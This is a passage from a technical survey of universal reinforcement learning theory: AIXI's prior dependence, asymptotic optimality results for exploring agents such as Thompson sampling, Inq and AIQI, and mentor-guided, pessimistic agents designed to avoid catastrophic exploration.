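One reply is that nobody would choose such machines. Leike and Hutter agree that they look unnatural and suggest that a definition of a natural machine should exclude them, but such a definition is hard to find.

*Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) expresses the hope that natural programming languages agree on which strings are simple, closely enough to rule out tailor-made machines. In 1965, Andrey Kolmogorov similarly supposed that reasonable choices would give complexity estimates that differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands (quoted in *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?*, 2008). This would be precise enough to speak of the complexity of *War and Peace*.

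A formal version of this idea would accept a machine only if it and some reference machine U can each run the other's programs after reading a short translator. Leike lists upper bounds on the lengths of these translators:

| Altered machine | Extra bits to run U on it | Extra bits to run it on U |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference prior for a lifetime of m steps | m | K(U) + K(m) + constant |
| Dogmatic prior for policy π | −log₂ ε, rounded up | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + constant |
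| Gödel prior, for AIXItl only | 0 | K(U) + K(formal system) + constant |

A limit of a few hundred extra bits for running the original machine would exclude the indifference prior for a lifetime of 1,000 steps, but not the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01, which needs only 7. Those 7 bits give the original mixture a weight of 1/128, so departing from π is worth less than 0.01.

A one-bit difference in the prior, which causes a predictor to make one extra error, can make AIXI lose almost half of its possible reward forever. If ν and ξ each have half of the weight, departing from a policy is worth at most 1/2, so AIXI sticks to any policy worth more than that.

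The other translator must contain the policy π, so limiting its length excludes dogmas about complicated policies. But many bad policies, such as always pulling the first arm, have very short programs. The requirement also leaves open which reference machine to use, and a machine with a short translator to a dogmatic one may itself be dogmatic.

The last row of the table concerns AIXItl, which acts only on programs whose reward estimates it can prove valid. Leike alters the machine U to search for a contradiction in AIXItl's formal system before running each program. If the altered machine found one, it would report an impossibly high reward estimate. Assuming the system is consistent, this never happens, and the altered machine always gives the same output as U. But proving any program valid on this machine would also prove the system consistent. By Gödel's theorem, a consistent system of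 this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so AIXItl finds no valid programs, whatever its limits on time and length.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) points out that only a machine's outputs affect Kolmogorov complexity, so choosing a machine amounts to choosing a program encoding. It suggests that it is easier to argue that an encoding is natural than that a machine is. This could help with AIXI's prior, but not with AIXItl's additional problem, because two machines with identical outputs can differ in what a formal system can prove about them.

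### The search for a machine-independent prior

Müller tried to determine which machines are natural using only how machines imitate one another. In the example with the million coin flips, the altered machine can imitate the ordinary one after reading a single bit, but the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate the altered one. If unnatural machines are generally hard to imitate, one could give each machine a probability according to how often others imitate it.

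To make this precise, Müller feeds random bits to a universal machine. After a machine reads a bit, it responds to all further input as some machine would, possibly the same one. The process moves to that machine if it is still universal, then repeats. If the process had a stationary distribution, meaning a set of probabilities that each move leaves unchanged, those probabilities would be natural weights for the machines. Averaging over all machines with these weights would then give a single prior.

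No such distribution exists. Müller constructs an endless series of universal machines, M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on. When Mᵢ reads i bits, it turns into an ordinary universal machine if they are all zeros, and into Mᵢ₊₁ otherwise. A process that starts at M₁ therefore stays in the series forever with probability

(1 − 1/2) · (1 − 1/4) · (1 − 1/8) · … ≈ 0.289

Müller compares the series to a computer virus because each machine mostly produces slightly modified copies of itself. The process can drift away and never return, so its long-run probability of being at any particular machine is 0.

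A more general argument is based on renaming strings. Suppose a computable rule swaps strings with each other, for example by turning every 0 into a 1 and vice versa, and we apply it to the output of every machine. The relations between the machines don't change, so a string and its replacement must have the same probability. With enough such rules, infinitely many strings would share one probability, which would have to be 0 because the total cannot exceed 1.

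The method does work for some restricted sets of machines. In one example, a particular string in the input resets every machine in the set to the same universal machine. But someone has to choose the string and the machine, and applying a swapping rule to the outputs gives another set that works just as well. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail, because objects can always be encoded as strings in more than one way. The argument rules out a unique answer, but it doesn't rule out making a reasonable choice among several.

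### Averaging, agreement and caution

Averaging over all universal machines doesn't avoid the arbitrary choice of a machine either, because the choice of weights is also arbitrary. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* proves that the result is always an ordinary Solomonoff prior, and that every Solomonoff prior can arise in this way.

People could also agree on a common reference machine, a "Schelling point", as *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes. They could still write programs in their preferred languages, counting the translators as background information. With a suitable machine, the constants in the theorems are small, and the exact choice matters little for prediction. For AIXI, agreement would make results comparable, but it wouldn't show that the agreed machine leads to good actions.

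Background information could help AIXI more directly. If a teacher makes the agent depart from π once and the agent then receives any reward, that reward refutes ν. However, the theorem allows any computable π, including one that matches the teacher's actions during training and then pulls the first arm forever. No fixed course of training therefore protects against every dogmatic prior, though a prior can stay dogmatic after training only if its π matches the teacher's actions.

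The most cautious reply is to accept only conclusions that hold for every universal machine. *Realism about the external world* (2026) adopts this rule for a theory based on algorithmic probability, in line with common practice in the field. Applied to AIXI, the rule cannot favor any first action, because each one is the only optimal choice under some universal machine.

On-policy convergence holds for every universal prior, including a dogmatic one, but an agent with a dogmatic prior still expects every alternative to its current policy to end in ruin. To test that expectation, it would have to explore more than is optimal under its prior, and in a world with traps the expectation might be correct.

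## Which exploring agents are guaranteed to succeed, and in what sense?

An agent that explores more than AIXI can avoid the failure proved in Orseau's theorem and overcome a dogmatic prior. Its guarantees then depend largely on how far ahead it plans and whether it chooses some actions at random.

A two-armed slot machine shows how strong and weak asymptotic optimality differ. One arm always pays 1 and the other always pays 0. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, consider a policy that pulls the bad arm at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Its mistakes become rarer, with 20 in the first million steps, so its average shortfall tends to 0 and it is weakly optimal. It isn't strongly optimal, because with γ = 0.9 its value is at least 0.1 below the best every time it pulls the bad arm.

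Lattimore and Hutter asked which of these goals an agent can reach in the class of all deterministic computable environments. Their main theorem has three parts:

- If the discount function is computable, no deterministic policy is strongly optimal.
- No computable deterministic policy is even weakly optimal.
- With discount factors 1/(k(k + 1)), no deterministic policy is weakly optimal, whether computable or not.

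### A lock that opens only after a long test

The proof of the first part uses a lever that the agent can push up or down at each step. In environment μ, "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0, so the value of a strongly optimal policy must approach 1/2. If the policy tests "down" by holding the lever there for long enough to use up a quarter of the discount weight, its value at the start of the test is at most 3/8. A strongly optimal policy can therefore run only finitely many such tests. Let T be a step after which it runs no more.

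Environment ν is the same as μ until step T. After that, holding the lever down for a whole test opens a lock, and "down" gives reward 1 from the last press of the test onward. The policy never completes a test, so its history is the same as in μ and its value stays at or below 1/2, while holding the lever down would have a value of at least 3/4.

With γ = 0.9, the first two steps carry 19% of the discount weight and the first three carry 27.1%, so a test takes three presses. Lattimore and Hutter write this horizon as H(1/4) = 2 because they count only the presses after the first. In ν, holding the lever down brings rewards of 0, 0, 1, 1 and so on, for a value of 0.9² = 0.81, compared with 0.5 for "up". In μ, a policy that runs the test and then returns to "up" has a value of 0.9³ · 0.5 ≈ 0.36 at the start of the test.

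A program for ν must contain T and compute the length of a test, so the theorem requires a computable discount function. Orseau's argument covered only Bayes-optimal agents, but the lock defeats every deterministic policy.

### Why no program can do it

The second part turns Putnam's adversary into an environment that runs the policy and gives a reward of 0 for the action the policy takes and 1 for any other. The policy gets no reward, while the best attainable value is 1 at every step.

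Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, note that a simple change to the argument for deterministic policies rules out strong optimality for computable random policies too. If the environment gives a reward of 1 only for whichever of two actions the policy is less likely to take, the policy gets an average reward of at most about 1/2 per step, so it isn't weakly optimal either.

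Lattimore and Hutter doubt that this matters much in practice, because the hostile environment has to be roughly as complex as the policy and the world is not usually an adversary. They see a possible exception when the environment is itself a learning agent, since each side could then keep growing more complex to outdo the other.

### When the horizon grows with age

With discount factors 1/(k(k + 1)), the weight from step t onward is Γₜ = 1/t, so half of it lies at step 2t or later. Planning this far ahead makes tests very long. A test that begins at step 1,000 may have to last until step 2,000, and one that begins at step 1,000,000 until step 2,000,000.

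The proof of the third part uses another lock. "Up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 1/4, but holding the lever down from some step t until step 2t may open the lock. If there is no lock, each such test lowers the policy's average value over its first 2t steps by at least 1/64, so a weakly optimal policy must stop testing at some point. If a lock starts working after that, holding the lever down has a value of at least 5/8, while the policy's value never exceeds 1/2, so the average shortfall stays near 1/8 or above.

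With γ = 0.9, by contrast, three presses are enough at any age. An agent can keep testing forever and still spend a vanishing share of its time on tests. For geometric discounting, Lattimore and Hutter use this to construct an agent that is weakly optimal with probability 1:

1. From a list of all deterministic computable environments, it takes the first one that fits the history as its model.
2. At each step n, it starts a burst of exploration with probability 1/n. The burst lasts about log n steps, and coin flips choose the actions.
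3. Outside these bursts, it follows the best policy for its model.

In its first million steps, the agent starts about 14 bursts on average and spends roughly a hundred steps on them. The number of bursts and their length have no limit. The model changes only finitely often, because the true environment is on the list. If the last model led to poor actions a fixed share of the time, infinitely many bursts would begin at such moments. Eventually the coin flips would, by chance, match the best policy for long enough to refute the model.

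### BayesExp explores when it expects to learn

The agent learns little from most random bursts of exploration. BayesExp, which Lattimore introduced in 2013, explores only when it expects to gain enough information. It measures the gain by the relative entropy between its weights after an experiment and its weights before.

For example, suppose the agent gives a probability of 1% to the three-press lock and 99% to an environment without a lock. Three presses would settle the question, so the expected information gain is

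0.01 · log₂(1/0.01) + 0.99 · log₂(1/0.99) ≈ 0.081 bits

AIXI would not run this test. With γ = 0.9, the test is worth about 0.37 on average, and "up" is worth 0.5. BayesExp ignores rewards when it decides whether to explore. *AIXIjs* (2017) describes its procedure:

1. Choose a series of thresholds that never rise and that tend to 0.
2. Find the policy with the highest expected information gain over a fixed horizon.
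3. If this gain is above the current threshold, follow that policy for one effective horizon.
4. Otherwise, act as AIXI would.

BayesExp tests the lock once its threshold falls below 0.081 bits, unless it expects to learn more from another experiment. Bursts of exploration become rare because the total information the agent can expect to gain is at most the entropy of its prior. If this entropy is 50 bits, the agent can expect at most 500 bursts that each have an expected gain of 0.1 bits or more.

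BayesExp is weakly optimal in classes that include stochastic environments, but according to Leike and colleagues, this requires an effective horizon that grows more slowly than the agent's age. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) notes that someone also has to choose the thresholds. In *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration*, Lattimore and Hutter (2014) proved that, in a very general class of environments, carefully combining the Bayes-optimal policy with an exploring one achieves the best possible worst-case bounds on the number of observations needed.

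### Thompson sampling acts on one guess at a time

Thompson sampling began in 1933 as a method for choosing between slot machines. Leike and colleagues use a version for general environments in which the agent draws an environment according to its current weights, follows that environment's best policy for one effective horizon, and then draws again.

They prove that this agent is asymptotically optimal in mean, which means that the expected gap between its value and the best attainable value tends to 0. Equivalently, for every ε > 0, the probability that this gap exceeds ε tends to 0. The theorem holds for any countable class that contains the true environment, however fast the horizon grows.

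To see why it works, let μ be the true environment, ρ an environment that the agent draws, and π_μ and π_ρ their best policies. If both environments keep a lasting share of the weight, the agent has a lasting chance of following either policy. On-policy convergence then makes its predictions accurate for both. With high probability, μ and ρ come to agree on what the two policies are worth:

V(π_μ, μ) ≈ V(π_μ, ρ) ≤ V(π_ρ, ρ) ≈ V(π_ρ, μ)

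The middle inequality holds because π_ρ is the best policy in ρ. Therefore, π_ρ is also nearly the best policy in the true environment.

This method can also overcome a dogmatic prior, such as the one that keeps AIXI from ever pulling the better arm of a slot machine. If the true environment has a share of 1 in 10,000, the agent will need 10,000 draws on average to pick it, unless drawing another environment leads it to pull the better arm sooner. At 459 steps per draw, that takes about 4.6 million steps.

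Optimality in mean and weak optimality both allow infinitely many bad mistakes. Optimality in mean requires the probability of a bad mistake to tend to 0, while weak optimality requires the share of time spent on bad mistakes to tend to 0. Neither property implies the other. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* and Cohen and colleagues call Thompson sampling weakly optimal, but Leike and colleagues explicitly left open whether it is.

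They show that Thompson sampling isn't strongly optimal, because it commits to a policy for a whole horizon. In their example, the agent can earn 1/2 at every step, or take a two-step detour that leads to a better reward from some unknown time on. The agent can never rule out that this time is still to come, so it keeps trying the detour. With γ = 0.9, turning back after the first step would be worth 0.45, but the agent has committed to the second step, so its value is at most 0.405, and this gap recurs forever.

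Exploration can also lose a lot of reward at first. Suppose there are 101 arms, of which the first gives a reward of 0.991, an unknown other arm gives 1, and the rest give nothing. The Bayes-optimal agent pulls the first arm for 100 steps and loses 0.9 in total compared with always pulling the best arm. Thompson sampling searches for the best arm and loses about 50.

### When total losses stay small

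Unlike asymptotic optimality, regret includes past losses. It is how much less total reward an agent gets in its first m steps than the best policy for those steps would get.

Leike and colleagues bound regret for recoverable environments, which have no traps. In such an environment, an agent can follow any policy until step t, switch to the best one, and lose almost no value if t is large. If the discount factors are also positive and decreasing, and the horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age, then the average regret per step tends to 0 for Thompson sampling and any other agent that is optimal in mean.

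Geometric discounting meets the conditions on the discount factors, but its horizon never grows, so the environment has to allow faster and faster recovery. This makes recoverability a very strong assumption. With discount factors of e^(−√t)/√t, the horizon grows. At step 1,000,000, 99% of the remaining weight falls on the next 9,200 or so steps, less than 1% of the agent's age. Environments with finitely many states are then recoverable if the agent can always get from any state to any other.

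An agent that uses Thompson sampling tries only policies that are optimal in some environment it considers plausible, so it may never learn what other actions do. BayesExp explores its environment class more completely, including parts that don't affect reward. *Exploration Potential* (2016) proposes a measure of how much an agent still has to learn that matters for reward, based on how far the values of optimal policies deviate from what the agent expects. An agent learns to act optimally if and only if this measure tends to 0.

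### Optimism works for finite classes

An optimistic agent assumes that it lives in the best world its evidence allows. Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, start with a finite class of deterministic environments:

1. Among the environments that fit the history, choose the one in which some policy has the highest value.
2. Follow that policy until a percept contradicts the chosen environment.
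3. Discard every environment that no longer fits, and choose again.

Each contradiction removes at least one environment from the finite class, so there can be only finitely many contradictions. After the last one, the agent receives the rewards it predicted. No remaining environment allows more reward, and the true environment is among them, so the agent acts optimally at every step from then on. Sunehag and Hutter point out that a Bayesian agent can fail even in a finite class where every environment has positive weight.

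The optimistic agent also makes only a bounded number of mistakes. With 1,000 environments and γ = 0.9, its value is more than 0.05 below the best possible on at most about 30,000 steps.

In an infinite class, this kind of optimism can fail completely. Suppose the class contains μ and, for every step T, a three-press lock that starts working at T. If μ is the true environment, three failed presses rule out every lock that was working when the agent began, but a lock that started working one step later would open at the next press. The agent therefore keeps pressing the lever forever and earns nothing.

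The method has to change when environments are stochastic, because the history may never strictly rule one out. Sunehag and Hutter's agent discards an environment when the probability it gives to the history falls below z times the highest probability any environment gives it. For every ε, the agent then eventually stays within ε of the best value with probability at least 1 − z(m − 1), where m is the number of environments. For 1,000 environments and a z of one in a million, this bound is about 99.9%.

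### Inq reaches strong optimality by exploring at random

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues proved that strong optimality is possible in the class of all computable environments, including stochastic ones. This doesn't contradict Lattimore and Hutter's theorem, which concerns deterministic policies. When a deterministic policy starts a three-press test in μ, its value drops from 0.5 to 0.36. A policy that starts the test only with some probability loses far less, because its value is an average over its future random choices.

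Suppose an agent in μ presses "down" with probability t^(−1/3) at each step t, independently of its earlier choices. At step 1,000,000 this probability is 1%, and the agent's value is about 0.495. The probability of three "down" presses in a row is about 1/t, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, so the agent never stops testing the lock, even though its shortfall tends to 0. It completes about seven tests on average between steps 1,000 and 1,000,000.

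A fixed exploration schedule doesn't work in every environment. In their later paper on the risks of exploration, Cohen and colleagues name changing environments as a key challenge for simple random exploration. For example, suppose "up" always gives a reward of 1/2, while "down" gives a reward of 1 only at steps 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, squaring each time. Suppose also that an agent explores with probability 1/ln t and otherwise presses "up". From step 65,536 onward, it will explore at these special steps only 0.18 times on average, so it will probably never notice the reward. With γ = 0.9, its value is then 0.05 below optimal at every special step.

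The agent that Cohen and colleagues designed in 2019 is called Inq, short for "Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner". Its exploration depends on what it expects to learn:

1. For every length m, it finds the m-step plan, or "expedition", with the highest expected information gain.
2. It takes the next action of that expedition with a probability proportional to this gain, but never above 1/(m²(m + 1)).
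3. With the remaining probability, it acts as AIXI would.

Inq also considers expeditions that would have begun up to m − 1 steps earlier, so it has some chance of completing each one. But it decides again at every step whether to continue. For three-step expeditions, the limit is 1/36 per step, so the chance of choosing all three steps of a given expedition is at most (1/36)³, or about 1 in 47,000. In the example with the special steps, the information Inq expects from pressing "down" at those steps doesn't shrink toward zero until it has tried. Its probability of trying doesn't either, so it eventually finds the reward.

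The proof combines three facts:

- There is only a finite amount of information to gain, so the probability of exploring tends to 0.
- This can happen only if even the most informative expeditions have little left to teach, so Inq's predictions become accurate for every plan of a given length.
- With accurate predictions, the action that AIXI would choose is nearly the best one, and Inq takes it almost always.

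The theorem requires the true environment to be in the class, the prior to have finite entropy, and the effective horizon to stay bounded. Cohen and colleagues ensure finite entropy by making the prior slightly steeper than the usual one, with weights proportional to 2^(−(1 + ε)K(ν)) for some ε above 0. Geometric discounting keeps the horizon bounded. Without a bound, the horizon could grow faster than Inq learns about long plans. Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon is strongly optimal in all computable environments.

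### AIQI predicts rewards without modelling the environment

Every agent described so far relies on models of its environment. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, present AIQI, short for "Universal AI with Q-Induction", which directly predicts how much reward will follow each action. It works as follows:

1. For each possible action, predict the discounted reward over the next H steps, rounded down to one of M levels.
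2. Take the action with the highest expected total, except that with a fixed probability τ choose an action at random.
3. Once those H steps have passed, compare the prediction with the actual total and update the weights of the predictors.

The delay in the last step complicates learning because the agent has to act again before it knows the result of its latest action. AIQI therefore uses N separate mixtures of predictors in turn, where N is at least H. Each mixture predicts only once every N steps, by which time the results of its earlier predictions are known.

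Kim and Lee prove that for any ε above 0, AIQI can be strongly optimal to within ε. This means that, for any margin larger than ε, its value eventually comes within that margin of the best possible value and stays there, with probability 1. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, their conditions allow one random choice in 1,000 steps, predictions that cover 66 steps and use 1,000 levels, and 104 mixtures.

AIQI does no planning, so it may seem surprising that it finds good long-term policies. The proof uses the inequality

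shortfall now ≤ γ · (expected shortfall at the next step) + one-step gap

The expectation is over the next percept, after a suitably chosen action. The one-step gap is how much AIQI could gain by choosing the best action now and following its usual policy afterwards. This gap becomes small as AIQI's predictions improve. These settings allow the inequality to be applied 39 times, which gives an upper bound of 0.9³⁹, or about 0.016, plus ten times the largest expected one-step gap.

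The random choices keep the predictions accurate for courses of action that AIQI would otherwise avoid. They never become rarer, so AIQI would also test "down" at infinitely many of the special steps. This continued exploration also means that its shortfall need not tend to 0. With two buttons, the guaranteed chance of pressing "down" three times in a row is only 1 in 8 billion, so the theorem ensures eventual success but not fast learning.

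Randomness is necessary for small ε. Kim and Lee write that Lattimore and Hutter's theorem rules out deterministic policies for every ε below 1/4. The published proof supports this only for ε below 1/8, because a test in μ may lower the policy's value by only 1/8.

The main assumption behind AIQI's guarantee is a grain of truth, meaning that its predictors include the actual probabilities of its rewards, which depend on its own future choices. A reflective oracle provides a class of predictors that meets this condition. Kim and Lee also extend the result to discount functions that decline at least as fast as a geometric one, and to several interacting AIQI agents. With probability 1, each of these agents eventually stays within ε of a best response to the others.

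They also prove that any agent that is strongly optimal to within ε in every environment of a class eventually comes within ε of the best value under the mixture ξ. By AIXI's own standard, such an agent then has little to gain from switching to AIXI's policy, though its extra exploration may have caused large losses earlier.

AIQI can choose badly when it learns from someone else's actions. Suppose each game lasts a fixed number of moves. The reward at the end is 1 for pressing A at every move, 0 for starting with A and later pressing something else, and 0.3 for starting with any other button. The recorded player often starts with A, but keeps pressing it to the end in only 15% of those games. AIQI learns that starting with A leads to an average reward of 0.15, so it prefers to start with another button. AIXI would learn the rules and press A throughout. Kim and Lee use a game of this kind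 to prove that AIQI need not be self-optimising, which means learning to act optimally from another policy's history whenever some policy can.

Their method also improves a result about Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI by Catt and colleagues that estimates the value of each action using models of both the environment and its own policy. The original proof that Self-AIXI is asymptotically optimal relied on an assumption about actions the agent doesn't take, and Kim and Lee consider that assumption unjustified. They show that Self-AIXI doesn't need it if the agent explores randomly at a fixed rate. Self-AIXI is then strongly optimal to within an ε that depends on that rate, provided its model classes contain the true environment and its own policy.

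### The guarantees side by side

The last column of the table refers to each agent in the class for which its guarantee holds.

| Agent | Guarantee | Main assumptions | Computable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lattimore and Hutter's agent with random bursts | Weak optimality | Deterministic computable environment, geometric discounting | No |
| BayesExp | Weak optimality | True environment in the class, horizon grows more slowly than age | No, if the class contains all computable environments |
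| Thompson sampling | Optimality in mean; average regret tends to 0 if the environment is recoverable | True environment in a countable class; extra conditions on discounting for regret | No, if the class contains all computable environments |
| Optimistic agent, no noise | Exactly optimal from some step on | Finite class, geometric discounting | In principle, up to rounding |
| Optimistic agent, with noise | Eventually within ε, with a chosen probability below 1 | Finite class, geometric discounting | In principle, up to rounding |
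| Inq | Strong optimality | True environment in the class, finite-entropy prior, bounded horizon | No for all computable environments, yes for finite classes |
| AIQI | Strong optimality to within ε | Grain of truth, discounting at least as fast as geometric | With a reflective oracle |
| Self-AIXI with random exploration | Strong optimality to within ε | True environment and own policy in its classes, geometric discounting | With a reflective oracle |

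## What does exploration cost when mistakes are permanent?

Under Lattimore and Hutter's definitions, an agent stuck in a trap still counts as asymptotically optimal. Suppose "stay" gives a reward of 1/2 each step until the agent chooses "jump", which makes every reward 0 from then on. One agent stays forever and another jumps at step 10. After 1,000 steps, the first has collected 500 and the second 4.5. Both satisfy strong asymptotic optimality in this environment, because no policy can earn more than 0 after the jump.

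In a second environment, jumping gives a reward of 1 forever. The agent can't tell the two environments apart until it jumps. An agent that never jumps falls short of the optimum by 1/2 forever in the second environment, so it isn't asymptotically optimal in a class that contains both. The agent that jumps at step 10 is asymptotically optimal in both.

Exploring more and more rarely doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the agent jumps with probability 1/t at each step t, starting at step 2. Its chance of not having jumped by step n is

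1/2 · 2/3 · 3/4 · … · (n − 1)/n = 1/n

which tends to 0. If it jumps with probability 1/t² instead, it has a 50% chance of never jumping. It then survives the cliff half the time, but it also misses the better reward half the time.

### Trying everything includes the fatal action

Cohen and colleagues proved a general version of this in their paper on curiosity. Their theorem concerns agents that are asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. Its one assumption about the true environment, called "No Heaven", is that the agent's value never approaches 1, so no course of action leads to near-maximal rewards forever. Individual rewards of 1 may still occur infinitely often.

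Under this assumption, if an agent is strongly optimal, then with probability 1 any given event will either happen or become inaccessible to the agent. An event remains accessible if a situation that a program can recognize keeps recurring, and if following some computable policy from that situation for a fixed number of steps would cause the event with at least a fixed probability ε. For weakly optimal agents, the situation has to recur in a positive share of all steps.

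The paper's title comes from applying the theorem to the agent's own destruction. Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave the meaning of "destroyed" open. It could mean that all future rewards are 0, or that percepts no longer depend on actions. They call an agent "incapacitated" if its destruction has become inaccessible. The word would be strange for a chess program, but they argue that an advanced agent in the real world must have lost much of its ability to act if it can no longer find any way to destroy itself.

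The proof first shows that the agent tries everything. Suppose a strongly optimal agent keeps returning to some situation but takes a certain action there only seven times. Consider a second environment that matches the true one until the eighth try and then gives a reward of 1 forever. If a program can generate the true environment's percepts, another can generate the second environment's, so the agent must approach the optimum there too. But the agent never makes the eighth try, so its history is the same in both environments. In the second environment, an eighth try would have a value of 1, while the No Heaven assumption keeps the agent's actual value below 1 by some margin. The shortfall therefore never vanishes, which contradicts strong optimality. Adding one step at a time extends the argument to plans of any length.

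So if a plan could destroy the agent and the opportunity to try it keeps recurring, the agent will keep trying it. If each attempt has a 1% risk of destroying the agent, it has about a 1% chance of surviving 459 attempts, and this chance tends to 0 as the attempts continue.

The theorem doesn't bound how long this takes. Cohen and colleagues add that Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq all try everything even without the No Heaven assumption. We can estimate the time for AIQI because it explores at a fixed rate. If it has two buttons and chooses at random once every 1,000 steps on average, it has at least a 1 in 2,000 chance of pressing each button at every step. If one button is fatal, AIQI has less than a 1% chance of surviving 10,000 steps.

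One objection is that people learn without trying everything. A commenter on *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a forum post about the paper, argued that someone who knows the laws of physics won't change tomorrow doesn't need to explore so exhaustively. The reply was that we are only "pretty sure" of this, and that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction. Another commenter pointed out that some exploration is safe once an agent has a good model of the world. A person trying a new food may not know whether it will taste good, but can be confident that it isn't poisonous. Both objections rely on prior knowledge, but an agent that has to succeed in every computable environment can't use such knowledge to rule anything out permanently.

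### What AIXI would risk

AIXI isn't asymptotically optimal, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Suppose AIXI assigns probability q to jumping giving a reward of 1 forever, and probability 1 − q to jumping being fatal. Jumping is then worth q and staying is worth 1/2, so AIXI jumps only if q is above 1/2.

This threshold doesn't depend on the discount factor. If an agent loses only one safe reward when a test fails, a patient agent with γ = 0.99 will accept a 1% chance of success. But patience doesn't make the test more attractive when the agent would lose all future reward, because the possible gain and the possible loss both extend over the whole future.

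AIXI can still be wrong about q. A bad prior could make it jump at the first step, just as a dogmatic prior can keep it from ever trying a harmless alternative.

### Should designers force an agent to explore?

Leike and Hutter suggest that adding an exploration component to AIXI could reduce the harm from a bad prior. Their paper led to a forum debate about whether agents need a minimum rate of exploration. Supporters of a minimum rate argued that an exploring agent, if it survives, will find the right explanation whichever universal machine it uses. They also thought it might be easier to choose an exploration rate that works for many priors than to find a prior that leads to the right amount of exploration.

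Opponents replied that an agent that tries everything can survive only where nothing can kill it, and Cohen and colleagues later proved a similar result. The opponents wanted an agent that maximizes expected reward under a better prior. Suppose two theories of physics fit all the evidence, and an experiment could decide between them but would destroy the universe if the first were true. Whether to run the experiment depends on how probable the first theory is, and a fixed exploration rate ignores that probability.

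Another proposal was to force exploration only during a training phase, with an operator overriding the agent's choices. But a prior could give a high weight to a world exactly like ours except that blowing up the sun brings enormous rewards, and no safe training could rule out that possibility.

An agent that must try each action with a probability of at least 1% per step will overcome a dogmatic prior on a two-armed slot machine within about 100 steps on average, but it will go over the cliff just as quickly. Its history before the first try can be the same in both cases, so setting a minimum rate already assumes something about how common traps are. This supports the opponents of forced exploration wherever traps exist, although they had no formula for the better prior they wanted. In a video game that restarts after each failure, forced exploration does no lasting harm.

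In the discussion of the curiosity paper, Dai asked about Bayes-optimality. According to the reply, a Bayes-optimal agent balances learning and safety better than an asymptotically optimal one, but not necessarily well, because the balance depends on its prior. A "parent" could guide the agent toward situations where it can learn with less risk.

### Letting a mentor explore

Cohen and colleagues made this idea precise with an agent called Mentee. It acts as AIXI would, except that it sometimes lets a mentor, such as a person or a program known to be safe, choose the next action. Like Inq, it explores with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn, but the mentor chooses every exploratory action. Mentee also learns to predict what the mentor would do.

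If the true environment and the mentor's policy are both in Mentee's classes, its priors have finite entropy and its horizon is bounded, then with probability 1:

- Mentee's probability of asking the mentor tends to 0.
- Its value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, to within any margin.

The mentor doesn't have to be an expert, and Mentee may do better than the mentor. But the mentor has to explore safely, and Mentee can still make a fatal mistake when it acts on its own. Like asymptotic optimality, Mentee's guarantee still holds after it falls into a trap, because the mentor could do no better from there.

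A mentor who only watches and intervenes might miss some dangers. Cohen and colleagues note that people can avoid a dangerous series of actions because it is too complicated for them to think of, and then fail to recognize it when an agent begins it. An agent can copy the mentor more directly in simpler settings. They report that Kosoy designed an agent for finite, fully observable environments that takes an action in a state only if the mentor has already done so there. Its total losses stay finite if the mentor always has some chance of choosing the best action. This approach may not work in a complex world, where the same state may never occur twice.

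### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, combine a mentor with caution about every action. Their agent works as follows:

1. Starting with the most probable environment, it collects environments until their total weight exceeds a number β, such as 0.95.
2. It finds the policy whose lowest value in any of these environments is as high as possible.
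3. It draws an environment and a model of the mentor according to their current weights. If the mentor would beat that worst-case value there by more than a random margin, or if the worst-case value is 0, it asks the mentor to act.
4. Otherwise, it follows its own policy.

Suppose the agent assigns 97% probability to an environment where jumping gives a reward of 1 forever, and 3% to one where jumping is fatal. AIXI would jump. So would the pessimistic agent with β = 0.95, because the first environment's probability alone exceeds β. With β = 0.99, the pessimistic agent has to consider both environments, so jumping has a worst-case value of 0 and its own policy is to stay. It may still ask the mentor if it thinks the mentor might jump. A mentor who knows that jumping is fatal will always stay, so the agent gradually stops asking.

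Like Mentee, this agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and asks for help with a probability that tends to 0. It also has a safety guarantee. Take any event that has never happened and that a program can recognize within suitable limits on time and memory. The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause it, rather than the mentor, is at most

(1 − β) / w(μ′)

Here μ′ is the true environment changed so that all rewards are 0 after the event, and w(μ′) is its prior weight. Until the event happens, μ′ makes the same predictions as the true environment, so the ratio of their weights stays constant. The true environment's weight is unlikely ever to fall far below its starting value. If β is close enough to 1, μ′ therefore probably stays among the environments that the agent considers. Causing the event then has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent does something else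 or asks the mentor.

The copy resembles the punishing environment in a dogmatic prior, but here the threat of punishment prevents catastrophes. The designers don't have to describe the event or think of it.

β may have to be extremely close to 1. If w(μ′) is 2^(−120), keeping the risk below 1% requires 1 − β to be below about 10⁻³⁸. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the true environment gains weight. If this raised the copy's weight to 2^(−21), 1 − β could be as large as about 5 in a billion.

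The guarantee applies to harmful and beneficial novelties alike, so strong pessimism may also prevent useful discoveries. It does not cover catastrophes that the mentor causes, and it assumes that actual rewards never fall below some positive minimum. Cohen and Hutter give no limit on how long the agent needs to reach the mentor's level, and the method is practical only for very simple classes of environments. They also cite Gaskett's 2003 experiments, in which extreme worst-case planning did more harm than good.

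A pessimistic agent can still do better than imitate its mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action that gives a reward of 1 and another that gives 1/2. For any β, the agent takes the better action more than half the time in the long run.

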